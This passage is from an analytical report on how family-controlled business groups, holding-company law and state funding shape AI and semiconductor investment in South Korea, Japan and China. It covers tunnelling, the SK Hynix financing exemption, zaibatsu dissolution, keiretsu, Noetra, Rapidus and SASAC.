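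T is the amount transferred, r is the family's share of profits at the company that receives it, and p is the family's share at the company that pays. Economists call such transfers tunnelling. If the family owned all of C, r and p would be equal and the family would gain nothing.

The family can also profit from a very wasteful transfer, as long as it receives more than 1.5 won for every 100 won that C loses. If the government has given C cheap loans or land, some of that help may end up with the supplier's owners. Compute deals would be a convenient way to make such transfers, because GPU prices vary with demand and outsiders can't easily tell what an affiliate should have paid.

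Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung argue in *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth* that these problems can slow a country's growth when a few families control a large part of its economy. Owners who bear little of the cost of a bad investment have less reason to avoid it, and other shareholders cannot remove them. These owners may also hold back a new product in one company because it would ruin the business of another they control.

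The three economists argue that stronger investor protection and more open capital markets would help new companies raise money, so the families have reasons to oppose both. Without protection, investors avoid unfamiliar companies, and the established groups remain the main source of capital. The economists call this cycle economic entrenchment.

This plausibly explains how a bad arrangement could survive, but it is harder to show that pyramids cause the damage. Countries with powerful families often have weak courts and shallow capital markets, and those conditions could produce both the pyramids and the slow growth. Family control also has some advantages. SK bought its stake in Hynix in 2012, when creditors controlled the company and memory chips were a notoriously unstable business. Dispersed shareholders might well have refused that risk.

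### Evidence of transfers in South Korea

Trade between affiliates makes up 35 percent of the big groups' sales, according to Edaily's *대기업 매출 35%가 계열사 거래”…총수일가 지분 높을수록 내부거래↑* (2026). The Korea Times (2025) reports about 13 percent for the ten largest groups over the past decade, probably because that figure leaves out sales to affiliates abroad.

Both reports find that companies in which the family owns more do more of their business with affiliates. Edaily adds that companies under special rules against private gain won most of this business without competitive bidding. Tunnelling would produce this pattern, but so could ordinary business. A family may own a large stake in a logistics or software company that exists mainly to serve the group, and the group may skip a tender to protect trade secrets. Proving tunnelling would require comparing the price with what an unrelated supplier would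 have charged, and these statistics don't include that comparison.

The private-gain rules apply to companies in which the family owns at least 20 percent, and to subsidiaries in which those companies own more than half. They covered 1,047 companies in 2026, up from 958 in 2025, according to *대기업집단 사익편취 규제대상 1047개…사상 첫 1000개 돌파* (김, 2026). The commission attributes this latest rise to eight newly designated groups, so it isn't evidence of more abuse. A much larger jump, from 265 to 835, followed a change in the law at the end of 2021.

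Outside shareholders can lose value without any overpriced contract. In a split listing, a parent company lists a subsidiary on the stock exchange and sells shares in it while keeping control. The parent's investors then own a smaller part of the business, and the market often values the parent's remaining stake at a discount. LG Chem, for example, moved its battery business into a subsidiary, LG Energy Solution, and then listed it. According to a study described by Edaily, LG Chem's share price fell immediately after it announced the separation, and its price-to-book ratio dropped significantly after the listing. The fall in share price is stronger evidence than the drop in the ratio, because Korean shares in general fell in 2022, the year of the listing.

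### How Korean law limits family control

The Fair Trade Act restricts how a group can use a small amount of capital to control many companies. In 2026 it requires 102 groups to disclose their affairs and sets stricter limits on cross-shareholding for 47 of them, according to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026). Companies in those 47 groups may not own shares in each other or create new circular shareholdings. The Act also contains the ban on guaranteeing affiliates' debts, which came out of the 1998 reforms.

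The number of ownership loops fell by 1,202 in the latest count, but this figure probably exaggerates the change. If A owns part of ten companies and each of them owns part of B, B's stake in A completes ten loops, and selling that stake ends all ten.

Many groups have replaced their loops with a holding company, whose main business is to own other companies. Asia Business Daily reports that 45 of 92 large groups had done so by September 2025, up from 8 in 2016. The law sets minimum stakes below the holding company. SK Square must own at least 20 percent of SK Hynix, but the minimum for newly listed subsidiaries is 30 percent. A holding company's second-tier subsidiary, or "grandchild", may own a Korean company below it only if it owns 100 percent of that company. This rule is meant to keep the structure simple and limit it to three tiers, and it is why C must own all of D in the worked example.

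These minimums apply to the stakes that the group's companies own. They limit how far a pyramid can dilute the family's share of profits, but they don't require the family to invest more in the holding company.

Another safeguard is the separation of industrial and financial capital, which prevents a non-financial holding company from owning banks, insurers and most other financial companies. Without it, a group could use depositors' or policyholders' money to buy control of more companies, or lend to its own affiliates on easy terms. The rule does not cover every group. Samsung and Hyundai Motor, for example, own financial businesses, and the Financial Services Commission has put both under special supervision (*FSC Announces Designation of Eight Non-holding Financial Groups for 2026*, 2026).

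A partial relaxation of the rules also lets holding companies own venture capital arms. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Orders Review of Easing Separation of Industrial and Financial Capital* lists the conditions. The holding company must own the whole venture arm, whose debt may not exceed twice its equity. Outsiders may supply at most 40 percent of a fund, and only about 20 percent of the arm's assets may go abroad. So far these arms are small. Thirteen of them invested 109.3 billion won in 151 deals in 2025, according to NewsTomato's *대기업집단, 지주회사 체제 확산…CVC 벤처투자도 확대* (2026).

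### New powers for outside shareholders

Changes to the Commercial Act since 2025 give outside investors more influence over boards. A 2025 amendment extended directors' duty of loyalty to cover all shareholders as well as the company. Before that, a board could more easily defend a deal that helped the controlling family and hurt other investors, as long as the company itself lost nothing.

Further changes took effect between July and September 2026. According to the Ministry of Justice's *기업의 결정에 주주의 다양한 시각을 더합니다* (2026), they strengthen the independence of outside directors and make cumulative voting mandatory at listed companies with assets of at least 2 trillion won, of which there were 210 at the end of 2025. Under cumulative voting, a shareholder gets one vote per share for each open seat and can give all of them to a single candidate. If n seats are open, a minority holding more than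 1/(n + 1) of the voting shares can be sure of electing one director. It needs just over 12.5 percent when seven seats are open but more than a third when only two are, so a company can weaken the rule by electing only a few directors at a time.

When shareholders elect members of the audit committee, which checks the accounts and management, the largest shareholder and its related parties may together vote no more than 3 percent of the shares. The number of committee members who must be elected separately has risen to two. If insiders own 40 percent and no other investor owns more than 3 percent, the insiders' share of the possible votes falls from 40 percent to less than 5 percent. These rules give outsiders a real chance to find out what affiliates are paying each other, though two directors cannot outvote the rest of the board.

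Jeong Jeom-sik, floor leader of the opposition People Power Party, argued in July 2026 that the new company law and a new labour law were holding back a planned semiconductor cluster in the southwest (박, 2026, *국힘 “노란봉투법·상법이 반도체 투자 막아…국정기조 전면 쇄신해야*). Delays are possible, but the company law doesn't forbid any investment that a board can justify to shareholders.

### The 50 percent proposal

The AI buildout has put pressure on the holding-company rules and the separation of industry and finance. In October 2025 OpenAI asked Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix to supply 900,000 memory wafers a month until 2029. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, President Lee Jae Myung ordered a review of the separation so that companies could raise the money, on condition that monopolistic abuses did not follow.

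By December the government planned to let a holding company's grandchild own 50 percent of its own subsidiary instead of 100, as part of a national strategy for AI investment. Lee (2025), in *South Korea to loosen corporate governance rules to supercharge AI investment*, describes it as potentially the largest corporate-governance reform in decades. The package would also let non-financial holding groups do some financial leasing. Together, the two changes would make a new kind of financing possible:

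1. SK Hynix sets up a special-purpose company and keeps at least half of its shares.
2. Outside investors buy the rest.
3. The company builds a chip factory, borrowing part of the cost.
4. SK Hynix rents the factory.

If a factory costs 20 trillion won and lenders supply half, SK Hynix must provide 10 trillion under the present rule and 5 trillion under the new one. SK said in 2025 that it would need about 600 trillion won over the next few years to expand memory production. The government says it wants to reduce the capital that companies must raise, permit more flexible structures and attract Korean and foreign investors. In July 2026 it also promoted the change as a way to build chip plants outside the capital region, according to Edaily's *증손회사 규제 완화해 호남 팹 속도 낸다* (2026).

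SK Hynix could instead issue new shares, but that could push SK Square's 20.07 percent stake below the legal minimum of 20 percent. SK Hynix could enlarge its share count by only about 0.35 percent before SK Square had to buy some of the new shares. If SK Hynix raised 10 trillion won this way, SK Square would have to contribute roughly 2 trillion. Using a special-purpose company avoids this expense, so the proposal protects the group's control of SK Hynix as well as financing its factories.

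Solidarity for Economic Reform, a civic group, made much the same complaint. It said SK Hynix should first use its profits and loans, then issue shares, and accused SK of asking the government for a way to avoid this. The case for using profits is stronger now because the chip boom has made SK far richer than when it first asked for help. Solidarity for Economic Reform also warned that a national investment fund might join the scheme and receive only rent, while Chey and SK Hynix made large profits at little risk.

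How fair that would be depends on the lease. If SK Hynix must pay rent for the factory's whole useful life, whatever happens to memory prices, the fund is making something close to a loan to a rich company, and a fixed return is reasonable. If SK Hynix can leave early, the public could be left with part of a specialised factory that few other companies could use.

Outside investors might also make some transfers harder. An institution that owns nearly half of a joint venture can insist on the right to see its accounts and veto deals with affiliates, which small shareholders of SK Hynix cannot do. But this protection depends on the contract. Cumulative voting is mandatory only for large listed companies, so the requirement wouldn't apply to an unlisted joint venture.

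The conditions seem narrow, although accounts differ. The 2025 plan covered only advanced industries, as a compromise between business and civic groups. *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors* (Wang, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would cover jointly funded semiconductor ventures. *반도체 투자 위해 지주사 규제 완화…증손회사 50% 특례 '쟁점'* (김, 2026) reports a plan for the second half of 2026 that would apply to national strategic technologies, including chips. If that category also covered AI infrastructure, a holding-company group might finance data centres in the same way.

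Edaily's *[사설]규제 풀어 속도내려는 ‘호남 팹’, 다른 지역에도 이렇게* (2026), an editorial, says the ruling Democratic Party was preparing to put the exemption into the special act on strategic industries, and calls for similar relief in other regions. There have been no reports since July of parliament passing or rejecting the exemption, so it was probably still pending in early December 2026.

### Stricter rules in the same year

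While the government was working on this exemption, its regulators were tightening other rules on the same groups. In July 2026 the Fair Trade Commission proposed raising the minimum stake in a newly listed subsidiary from 30 percent to the level for unlisted ones, according to 김 (2026), in *공정위, 대기업 규율 '고삐'…사익편취·중복상장 기준 손질*. The minimum for unlisted subsidiaries is 50 percent. If a family owns 25 percent of the holding company, raising the stakes at two levels below it from 30 to 50 percent would increase the family's share of the bottom company's profits from 2.25 to 6.25 percent, bringing its interests closer to those of other shareholders.

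The commission also wants to ignore treasury shares, which a company has bought back, when it decides whether the private-gain rules apply. If a family owns 19 of a company's 100 shares and the company holds 10 itself, the family's stake counts as 19 percent today. Under the new method it would be 19 out of 90, or 21.1 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold.

A separate draft decree would close gaps in the rules on venture arms and debt guarantees. Asia Business Daily's *Blocking CVC Fund Loophole Investments and SPC Debt Guarantees* reports that a holding company's venture arm may not invest in the controlling family's companies, but can invest in an outside fund that does. The decree would ban it from investing in a fund whose main purpose is to invest in those companies. It would also stop a group from using a special-purpose company to borrow from a bank and lend the money to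 one affiliate while another affiliate promises to take over the debt. The comment period ended on 1 September.

The ban on disguised guarantees may be relevant to the factory scheme, which also uses special-purpose companies. Rent for a working factory is not a guarantee, but if SK Hynix promised to pay whatever the special-purpose company owed its bank, even if the factory never opened, that promise would be hard to distinguish from one. Regulators would need to examine each lease as well as the ownership percentages.

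The new rules on split listings do the most to make boards answer to outside shareholders. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC and KRX Propose Details of Rules and Guidelines* (2026) requires a parent company's board to assess the effect on its shareholders, prepare ways to protect them, consult them, vote formally and disclose each stage. An independent committee must review the plan first. A company listing a business it has split off always needs shareholders' consent, and the 3 percent cap applies to that vote. In other cases, consent is the clearest way to satisfy the exchange, though small subsidiaries can qualify without it.

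Solidigm is an early test of these rules. SK Hynix formed the data-storage company from a business it bought from Intel, and may list it on the Nasdaq. Investors object that a listing would reduce the value of their SK Hynix shares (Lee, 2026, *SK hynix faces backlash over potential Solidigm Nasdaq listing*). SK Inc. holds its stake in Solidigm through SK Square, SK Hynix and a US subsidiary. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, told parliament in October that both SK Square and SK Hynix must carry out the five duties (김, 2026, *이억원 금융위원장 “솔리다임 미국상장, 중복상장 규제 대상”*).

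Those duties are harder to enforce abroad because the Korea Exchange has no direct authority over an American listing (Lee, 2026, *Solidigm's potential Nasdaq IPO*). Korean regulators would have to act against SK Hynix or use securities filing requirements to delay the sale. SK Hynix says it has made no final decision.

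## How Japanese groups bound themselves together, and what breaking them up achieved

South Korean law limits how much control a family can get from a small stake. The Allied occupation of Japan went much further after 1945, when it took the zaibatsu families' shares and had those shares sold. The families never regained control, but many of their former companies soon regrouped under salaried managers. Japan now puts public money into a chipmaker, Rapidus, and an AI developer, Noetra, which dozens of the country's largest companies own jointly.

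### How a zaibatsu worked

In a zaibatsu, a family and its close associates owned most of a holding company. The holding company was by far the largest shareholder in a bank, a trading house, mines and factories, and these had subsidiaries of their own. This was a control pyramid, but usually with larger stakes at each level than in a modern chaebol. Member companies rarely sold one another's shares to outsiders, according to FindLaw's *Zaibatsu and “Keiretsu”*. The holding company chose the senior executives and approved large investments, while the family mostly stayed out of daily management.

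Through their banks, the families could use other people's savings. According to estimates in a 1945 magazine article reproduced by Old Magazine Articles, six family-controlled banks and their subsidiaries held more than a third of private bank deposits, and the families' trust companies held about 70 percent of trust deposits.

FindLaw reports that Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo controlled 28 percent of the assets of the 100 largest companies between 1914 and 1929, and 22.9 percent of the assets of all Japanese stock companies in 1945. Their position was stronger in 1945 despite the lower percentage, because it was a share of all stock companies' assets, including those of thousands of small companies.

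The war probably did more than peacetime competition to make the groups so large. The four biggest, including Yasuda, held about 10 percent of all paid-in corporate capital in 1937 and about 25 percent in 1945. From 1944, the government assigned each munitions company a bank that had to finance it, and many of these pairings survived the war.

### What the occupation did

The occupation started with the holding companies. On 6 November 1945 the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, in *SCAPIN-244* (1945), approved a Japanese plan to dissolve those of Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. On the same day, the four owning families lost the right to sell or transfer their property. A year later, under *SCAPIN-1363* (1946), they had to hand that property over to the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, a Japanese agency.

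The commission sold the shares, often to employees, and compensated the families with government bonds. A wealth tax of up to 90 percent and very high inflation eliminated much of the families' remaining wealth. By 1949 individuals owned about 69 percent of listed shares.

In January 1947 the occupation extended its purge of wartime leaders to business, and well over a thousand senior executives lost their posts. The *Law for Termination of the Zaibatsu Family Control* later removed the families' relatives and appointees. It covered, among others, companies with capital above 10 million yen in which the groups had held at least 30 percent. Most of the replacements were younger managers from the same companies, who no longer had a controlling owner above them.

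Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the Antimonopoly Act in April 1947 to stop the groups from re-forming. The Act banned holding companies and cartels, barred industrial companies from owning shares in one another, and limited a bank's stake in any other company to 5 percent.

The last measure, a deconcentration law of December 1947, was the most ambitious and achieved the least. Officials listed 325 companies as candidates for reorganisation under the law. But by then the American government wanted Japan to recover quickly as an ally against communism, and only 18 companies had to reorganise, 11 of them by splitting up. None of the big banks had to reorganise. Some of the splits did not last. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was split into three companies in 1950, which merged again in 1964, and the two main successors of Japan Steel merged to form Nippon Steel in 1970.

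### Whether it worked

The dissolution ended family control. Hirai (1997) shows that Mitsubishi's holding company tried to keep its committees of senior managers going informally during its liquidation. The attempt failed because the operating companies had become independent.

The effect on the companies' performance is less clear. Yafeh (1995), in *Corporate ownership, profitability, and bank-firm ties*, uses data from a report submitted to General MacArthur and finds that reformed firms tended to do worse than others in their industries. He attributes this to scattered ownership, which left nobody with enough at stake to monitor the managers.

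Removing a large owner could plausibly have harmed these firms, but the comparison has other possible explanations. The purge hit many of the same firms, so part of the damage may have come from losing experienced executives. Lower profits may also reflect a loss of market power, which would be good for customers. And if the reforms helped independent rivals, as the Korean reforms of 1998 seem to have done, reformed firms would fall behind their peers without doing any worse than before.

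The effect of ownership is hard to isolate because companies normally choose their owners partly to suit their circumstances. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Miwa and Ramseyer, 2003) treats the dissolution as a natural experiment because an outside power, the occupation, removed the major shareholders. However, it removed them from many of the most successful companies rather than from a random selection, and unusually successful companies tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

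Preliminary results in *Corporate Governance and Performance in Twentieth-Century Japan* indicate that before the war, having a large shareholder improved a firm's performance, but belonging to a zaibatsu did not. If these results hold, the occupation could have broken the ties between companies while keeping concentrated ownership of each one.

### How the companies regrouped

Scattered ownership also made companies easy to buy. In 1952 an investor acquired about a third of a property company that owned much of Mitsubishi's office land in central Tokyo, and other Mitsubishi companies paid heavily to buy him out. According to Morck and Nakamura's *A Frog in a Well Knows Nothing of the Ocean*, managers responded to such raids by placing small blocks of shares with friendly companies. Amendments to the Antimonopoly Act made this possible. One in 1949 let industrial companies own shares in each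 other again, and one in 1953 raised the limit on a bank's stake in another company to 10 percent.

Suppose ten companies each own 3 percent of the other nine. Each stake is small, but together a company's nine partners own 27 percent of it. If they refuse to sell, a raider who wants more than half the votes must buy over 68 percent of the remaining shares. Mergers and charter changes need two-thirds of the votes cast, so if holders of 80 percent of the shares vote, the partners' 27 percent is just enough to block them.

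This protection can cost almost nothing. If the ten companies issue the new shares to one another at the same time and price, each pays out as much as it receives. The managers invest none of their own money and become much harder to remove.

The friendly shareholders also have little reason to be strict. If the managers of one company waste 10 billion yen, each ally bears 0.3 billion of the loss and outside shareholders together bear 7.3 billion. An ally that complains may lose support at its own shareholder meeting. Managers can therefore stay entrenched without a controlling family, even if every company in the circle is badly run.

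Morck and Nakamura distinguish horizontal keiretsu, which link companies in different industries, from vertical ones, such as Toyota and its suppliers. By the 1970s there were six large horizontal groups, three of them descended from Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo. Each had a main bank, which was usually its members' largest lender and one of their larger shareholders. The presidents of the leading companies also met regularly in councils such as Mitsubishi's Friday Club. Unlike the old holding companies, these councils had no legal authority over the members.

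### Did the keiretsu exist?

The economists Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap think the main bank was useful. In a 1991 study with David Scharfstein, they found that when cash was short, companies with close ties to a large bank cut their investment less than companies with weaker ties. This is probably because a bank that knows a borrower well can tell a temporary shortage from a hopeless business. In related research, the three found that companies in financial trouble also invested more if they had a main bank.

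Hoshi and Kashyap think the system worked better in some periods than in others. In their 2001 book, *Corporate Financing and Governance in Japan*, they trace much of it to wartime controls and to post-war limits on other ways of raising money. When the government relaxed those limits in the 1970s and 1980s, the best companies turned to the bond market, and banks lent more to riskier borrowers, many of them in property. After property prices collapsed, banks often kept insolvent customers in business. Hoshi, Kashyap and Ricardo Caballero found that healthy companies invested and hired less in industries with many such "zombies".

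Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *The Fable of the Keiretsu*, reject nearly all of this. They argue that the groups lacked economic substance from the start and that mutual shareholdings were trivial even when the ties were supposedly strongest. They claim that a private research institute drew up the first membership lists in the 1950s to sell to Marxist economists looking for "monopoly capital", and that other lists relied on whether company presidents sometimes met for lunch. Studies that use these lists, they say, give results that change with the list or depend on a few unusual companies.

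That is a serious problem for statistical work on the groups, though it does not show that the groups did nothing. Puchniak's *A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"* objects that a flawed description of something does not prove that it never existed, and that Miwa and Ramseyer offer too little comparison with other countries. Small stakes can also matter when combined. In the worked example, a 3 percent holding is trivial on its own, but nine of them can block a merger. Surveys by Japan's Fair Trade Commission in the late 1980s found that members of the six groups together held a little over a fifth of the average member's shares.

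Miwa and Ramseyer are more convincing about who was in charge. Unlike a zaibatsu's holding company, a presidents' council could not dismiss a president or move money from one company to another. The keiretsu were better at preventing outside takeovers than at controlling their own members.

### Whether the ministry picked winners

The industry ministry, then called MITI, influenced the groups and their rivals. Chalmers Johnson, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), describes it as the pilot of a "developmental state". The ministry rationed foreign currency, approved licences for foreign technology, steered cheap public loans and gave companies informal instructions that they rarely ignored. Johnson argues that officials worked through private companies and preserved competition among them, rather than simply replacing the market.

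Richard Beason and David Weinstein (1996) compared government loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief across 13 Japanese sectors between 1955 and 1990. They found that a disproportionate share went to slow-growing sectors, such as mining and textiles, and found no evidence that support raised productivity. This is not very surprising, since governments often protect declining industries because they have many workers and well-organised lobbies. But the findings undermine the idea that Japan grew because its officials could identify the industries of the future.

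The study's totals leave out the ministry's informal instructions and currency permits. It also compares whole sectors, so it cannot show whether officials chose the right companies within them. Individual cases suggest that they sometimes chose badly. The ministry held up the foreign currency that Sony needed for its transistor licence in the early 1950s, and in 1963 it backed a bill that could have kept newcomers like Honda out of car making. The Diet never passed the bill. Sony and Honda are now two of the four core members of Noetra.

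### How the ties loosened

Mutual shareholdings began to shrink in the 1990s, mainly because they had become expensive. Share prices had collapsed, and the banks needed capital to cover bad loans. From 2001, new accounting rules made companies report these shares at market value, so a fall in an ally's share price weakened their own balance sheets. A law passed that year limited each bank's shareholdings to the amount of its core capital.

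By one common estimate, mutual holdings fell from about 18 percent of the stock market in the late 1980s to less than 8 percent in 2003. Foreign investors, who had little reason to protect managers, increased their share of the market from about 5 percent in 1990 to around 30 percent. The Corporate Governance Code of 2015 required listed companies to explain why they kept mutual holdings. Banks also merged across the old group lines, as Sumitomo's and Mitsui's main banks did in 2001.

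While this was happening, the Diet amended the Antimonopoly Act to legalise pure holding companies again. It passed the amendment in June 1997, and the change took effect that December, fifty years after the ban. The Act still forbids a group that creates an "excessive concentration" of economic power. One of the commission's tests is whether a group has assets above 15 trillion yen and large companies in at least five industries. Unlike those of 1945, most modern holding companies have many shareholders and no controlling family.

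### Many small grants and one large contract

Japan's first big programme for AI models, GENIAC, has supported a wide range of developers. Since February 2024 the industry ministry and NEDO, a state agency that funds research, have used it to subsidise compute for them. The projects in NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* include models for self-driving cars, pharmacy, food retail and anime. Many recipients are start-ups or research institutes.

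Support for cloud companies was more concentrated. In April and May 2024 the ministry offered six of them a combined total of up to about 114.5 billion yen towards GPUs and data centres. Sakura Internet could receive up to 50.1 billion, SoftBank 42.1 billion, KDDI 10.2 billion and three smaller companies a combined 12.1 billion. Treating these awards as market shares gives an HHI of about 3,400, well above the American threshold for high concentration. But Sakura, the biggest recipient, was an independent cloud provider outside the old groups. It may now form closer ties with one of them. In November 2026 Sakura and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries agreed to explore building modular data centres together, according to Evertiq's *MHI partners with SAKURA to build Japan’s sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026).

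The government chose a single consortium to develop its national model. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) required every applicant to cover all three areas of development, from language to robotics, as well as a separate research programme. Small and medium-sized companies and start-ups could earn extra points if they had an important role and a direct contract, but a start-up could not realistically bid alone.

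Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that on 30 June 2026 the ministry selected Noetra and a national research institute, and promised 387.3 billion yen. The total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, or $6.2 billion according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026), with later payments depending on progress. NEDO had originally set the first year's limit at 383.4 billion yen "in principle".

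Noetra has 44 investors. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each own more than 10 percent, according to Particle's *Japan’s Tech Giants Launch ‘Physical AI’ Venture to Build Trillion-Parameter Models*. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lists participants including Mitsubishi Electric, Nippon Steel, Japan's three largest banks and the start-ups Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Noetra plans to open a data centre in June 2028 with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

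NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* justifies government funding by arguing that no Japanese company could easily afford enough GPUs alone, and that foreign export rules could suddenly change the market. According to Asia Times, Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warns that a factory might have to stop its production lines if a foreign government restricted the AI that controls them.

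### What the state keeps

The terms are unusually good for the public. Japanese research contracts normally let a company keep the patents from publicly funded work. Here, NEDO keeps the rights to the main model because it wants many Japanese companies to use it, rather than one to monopolise it. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカル AIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026) requires Noetra to hand over patents and the copyright in its programs and databases free of charge. Japanese developers are to receive the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so they can adapt the model and run it themselves.

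NEDO also owns any equipment worth at least 500,000 yen that a company buys for the project. 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that public money pays for the 27,500 GPUs. If so, the state could in theory give them to another developer if Noetra did badly. Hyundai's publicly financed GPUs, by contrast, belong to a company in its group.

Outside experts review the project every year and can recommend changing or ending it, but the timing weakens this safeguard. The first contract runs until the end of March 2028, about three months before the data centre opens. Officials will have to decide whether to extend it when most of the hardware money has probably been spent and the project has produced few results.

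SoftBank also has a potential conflict of interest. It is a core shareholder in Noetra, one of its executives became Noetra's president, and it has promised to provide AI infrastructure. If SoftBank overcharged an ordinary company by 10 billion yen for a data centre, the other shareholders would object because they would bear most of the loss. But if NEDO reimbursed Noetra for the data centre, the other shareholders would lose nothing and taxpayers would pay the extra 10 billion. Noetra's 43 other investors therefore have little reason to challenge SoftBank's prices, and preventing overcharging depends largely on how strictly NEDO audits the project's costs.

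### Rapidus

Rapidus wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido by the 2027 fiscal year. In February 2026 the government invested 100 billion yen in it and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion. The companies include Sony, Toyota, SoftBank and Fujitsu (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors*). The government added 150 billion in June, which brought its total investment to 250 billion yen (Argus, *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project*, 2026). That is about 59 percent of the 424.95 billion yen that Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports Rapidus had raised.

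The state has far fewer votes in Rapidus than its investment would normally give it. Under the February deal it holds 11.5 percent of the votes, rising to as much as 40 percent if Rapidus gets into difficulty, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, describes the increase as a right to take majority control. The government also has a golden share, which lets it veto major decisions such as the appointment of directors.

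Like a chaebol's controlling family, the private companies that invested in Rapidus hold most of the votes although they supplied less than half of the capital. The government accepted this to keep the management private, which may protect Rapidus from political interference. The government can also use its golden share to block a bad decision, though a veto does little to make managers adopt a better one.

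Shares are only a small part of the public support for Rapidus. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) cites an estimate by the broadcaster NHK that the state has provided 2.6 trillion yen in all. Rapidus expects to need about 5 trillion yen, according to TrendForce (2025). The ministry now plans to invest another 400 billion yen over the three years to fiscal 2029 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026).

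| Programme | Main recipients | Public money | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIAC | Start-ups, institutes, some large firms | Compute subsidies | Conditions on each grant |
| Cloud support, 2024 | Sakura, SoftBank, KDDI | Up to 114.5 billion yen | More domestic GPUs |
| National model | Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen | Model rights, equipment, yearly reviews |
| Rapidus | Rapidus and its shareholders | About 2.6 trillion yen | Shares, golden share, extra votes in a crisis |

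The ministry has made it hard to believe that it would let Rapidus fail. When the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced the first investment, he called it "a national project that must succeed for the national interest" (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus*, 2025). Lenders could reasonably treat that as an implicit guarantee. Export customers disciplined some of the Korean companies that Park Chung-hee supported, but *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Rapidus still had no committed customer for large volumes in July 2026.

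### Old groups and new consortia

Noetra and Rapidus have little in common with a zaibatsu. No family or holding company runs them, and their shareholders include rivals. They look more like keiretsu, because many companies own small stakes and the big banks take part. But Noetra and Rapidus don't own shares in their shareholders. Honda's stake in Noetra, for example, does not protect Honda's managers from a takeover, because Noetra owns no Honda shares.

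A closer precedent is the chip research project of 1976 to 1980, in which the ministry paid about two-fifths of the cost and five rival electronics companies did the work. They shared the basic research and then competed to sell memory chips. Noetra could work the same way if it gives outsiders and shareholders the same model at the same time. If the 44 investors got each version six months early, the taxes of companies outside the consortium would have helped pay for their competitors' advantage.

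A more likely problem is that Japan will end up with only one serious developer of large models. Noetra has drawn in two of the start-ups that might have challenged it and many of the biggest potential customers. In South Korea, Motif at least had the chance to outscore much larger companies on benchmarks. GENIAC could sustain some rivals, but its recipients mostly build specialised models, and the government expects the national model to be the base for such models.

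The hardest question about Rapidus's ownership will come with its share listing, planned for fiscal 2031. A sale to a wide range of investors could return much of the public's money and leave no single group in control. If the government instead sold its stake cheaply to the companies that already have most of the votes, they would acquire a chip factory that taxpayers had largely paid for.

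## How the Chinese state directs its champions

The Japanese government influences Rapidus through shares, a veto and a contract. China's party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs) has similar tools, along with party committees inside companies, control over many executives' careers, and surveillance data that AI developers want. It can direct private companies in which it owns almost no shares, though it has sometimes failed to get companies it owns outright to follow orders.

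### What ownership gives the state

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds all the shares in the parent companies of China's central state-owned groups. Lin and Milhaupt's *We Are the (National) Champions* describes a typical group as having a core company at the top, a listed company that raises money from outside investors, a finance company that acts as an internal bank, and research institutes. The group also has ties to other groups, to companies owned by local governments, and to party and government bodies.

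The party's strongest tool for directing these groups is probably its control of executives' careers. Its Organisation Department appoints the top executives of the fifty or so largest groups. The party and SASAC also move executives between groups in the same industry, as they did in telecommunications in 2004 and 2007, so executives have little reason to ruin a competitor they may soon run. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which build many of the country's data centres, compete for customers, but SASAC is the ultimate controlling shareholder of all three. An HHI calculated by owner for these three companies would be 10,000, the maximum, whatever their market shares.

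SASAC has limited control over the groups. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) describes cases in which the groups did not do what it wanted. In 2010 SASAC ordered 78 groups to leave the property business, but almost three years later fewer than a quarter had done so, and many had expanded. It also planned to put about two dozen small groups into a new holding company, but they resisted, and a year after its launch the company had acquired only one. The groups also kept most of their profits, because the government returned more than 92 percent of their 2012 dividends as subsidies.

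The telecoms equipment maker ZTE shows how far ownership and management can diverge. In 2012 two state-owned entities held 51 percent of its holding company, which held 30.76 percent of ZTE. This pyramid entitled the state to about 15.7 percent of ZTE's profits. The state shareholders left management to the private minority by contract, in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return, whereas a chaebol family in that position would run the company itself.

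Milhaupt and Zheng also find that when the government does change a state company's behaviour, it usually acts as a regulator. When two state-owned liquor makers, Maotai and Wuliangye, set minimum resale prices, the price regulator warned them that they were breaking competition law, and both gave way without the state using its votes as a shareholder.

### Private companies with public ties

China's private companies are less independent of the state than their ownership suggests. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the country's 100 largest private companies had served in bodies such as the national or local people's congresses. These bodies have little formal power, but membership signals loyalty and helps a founder meet bankers and regulators.

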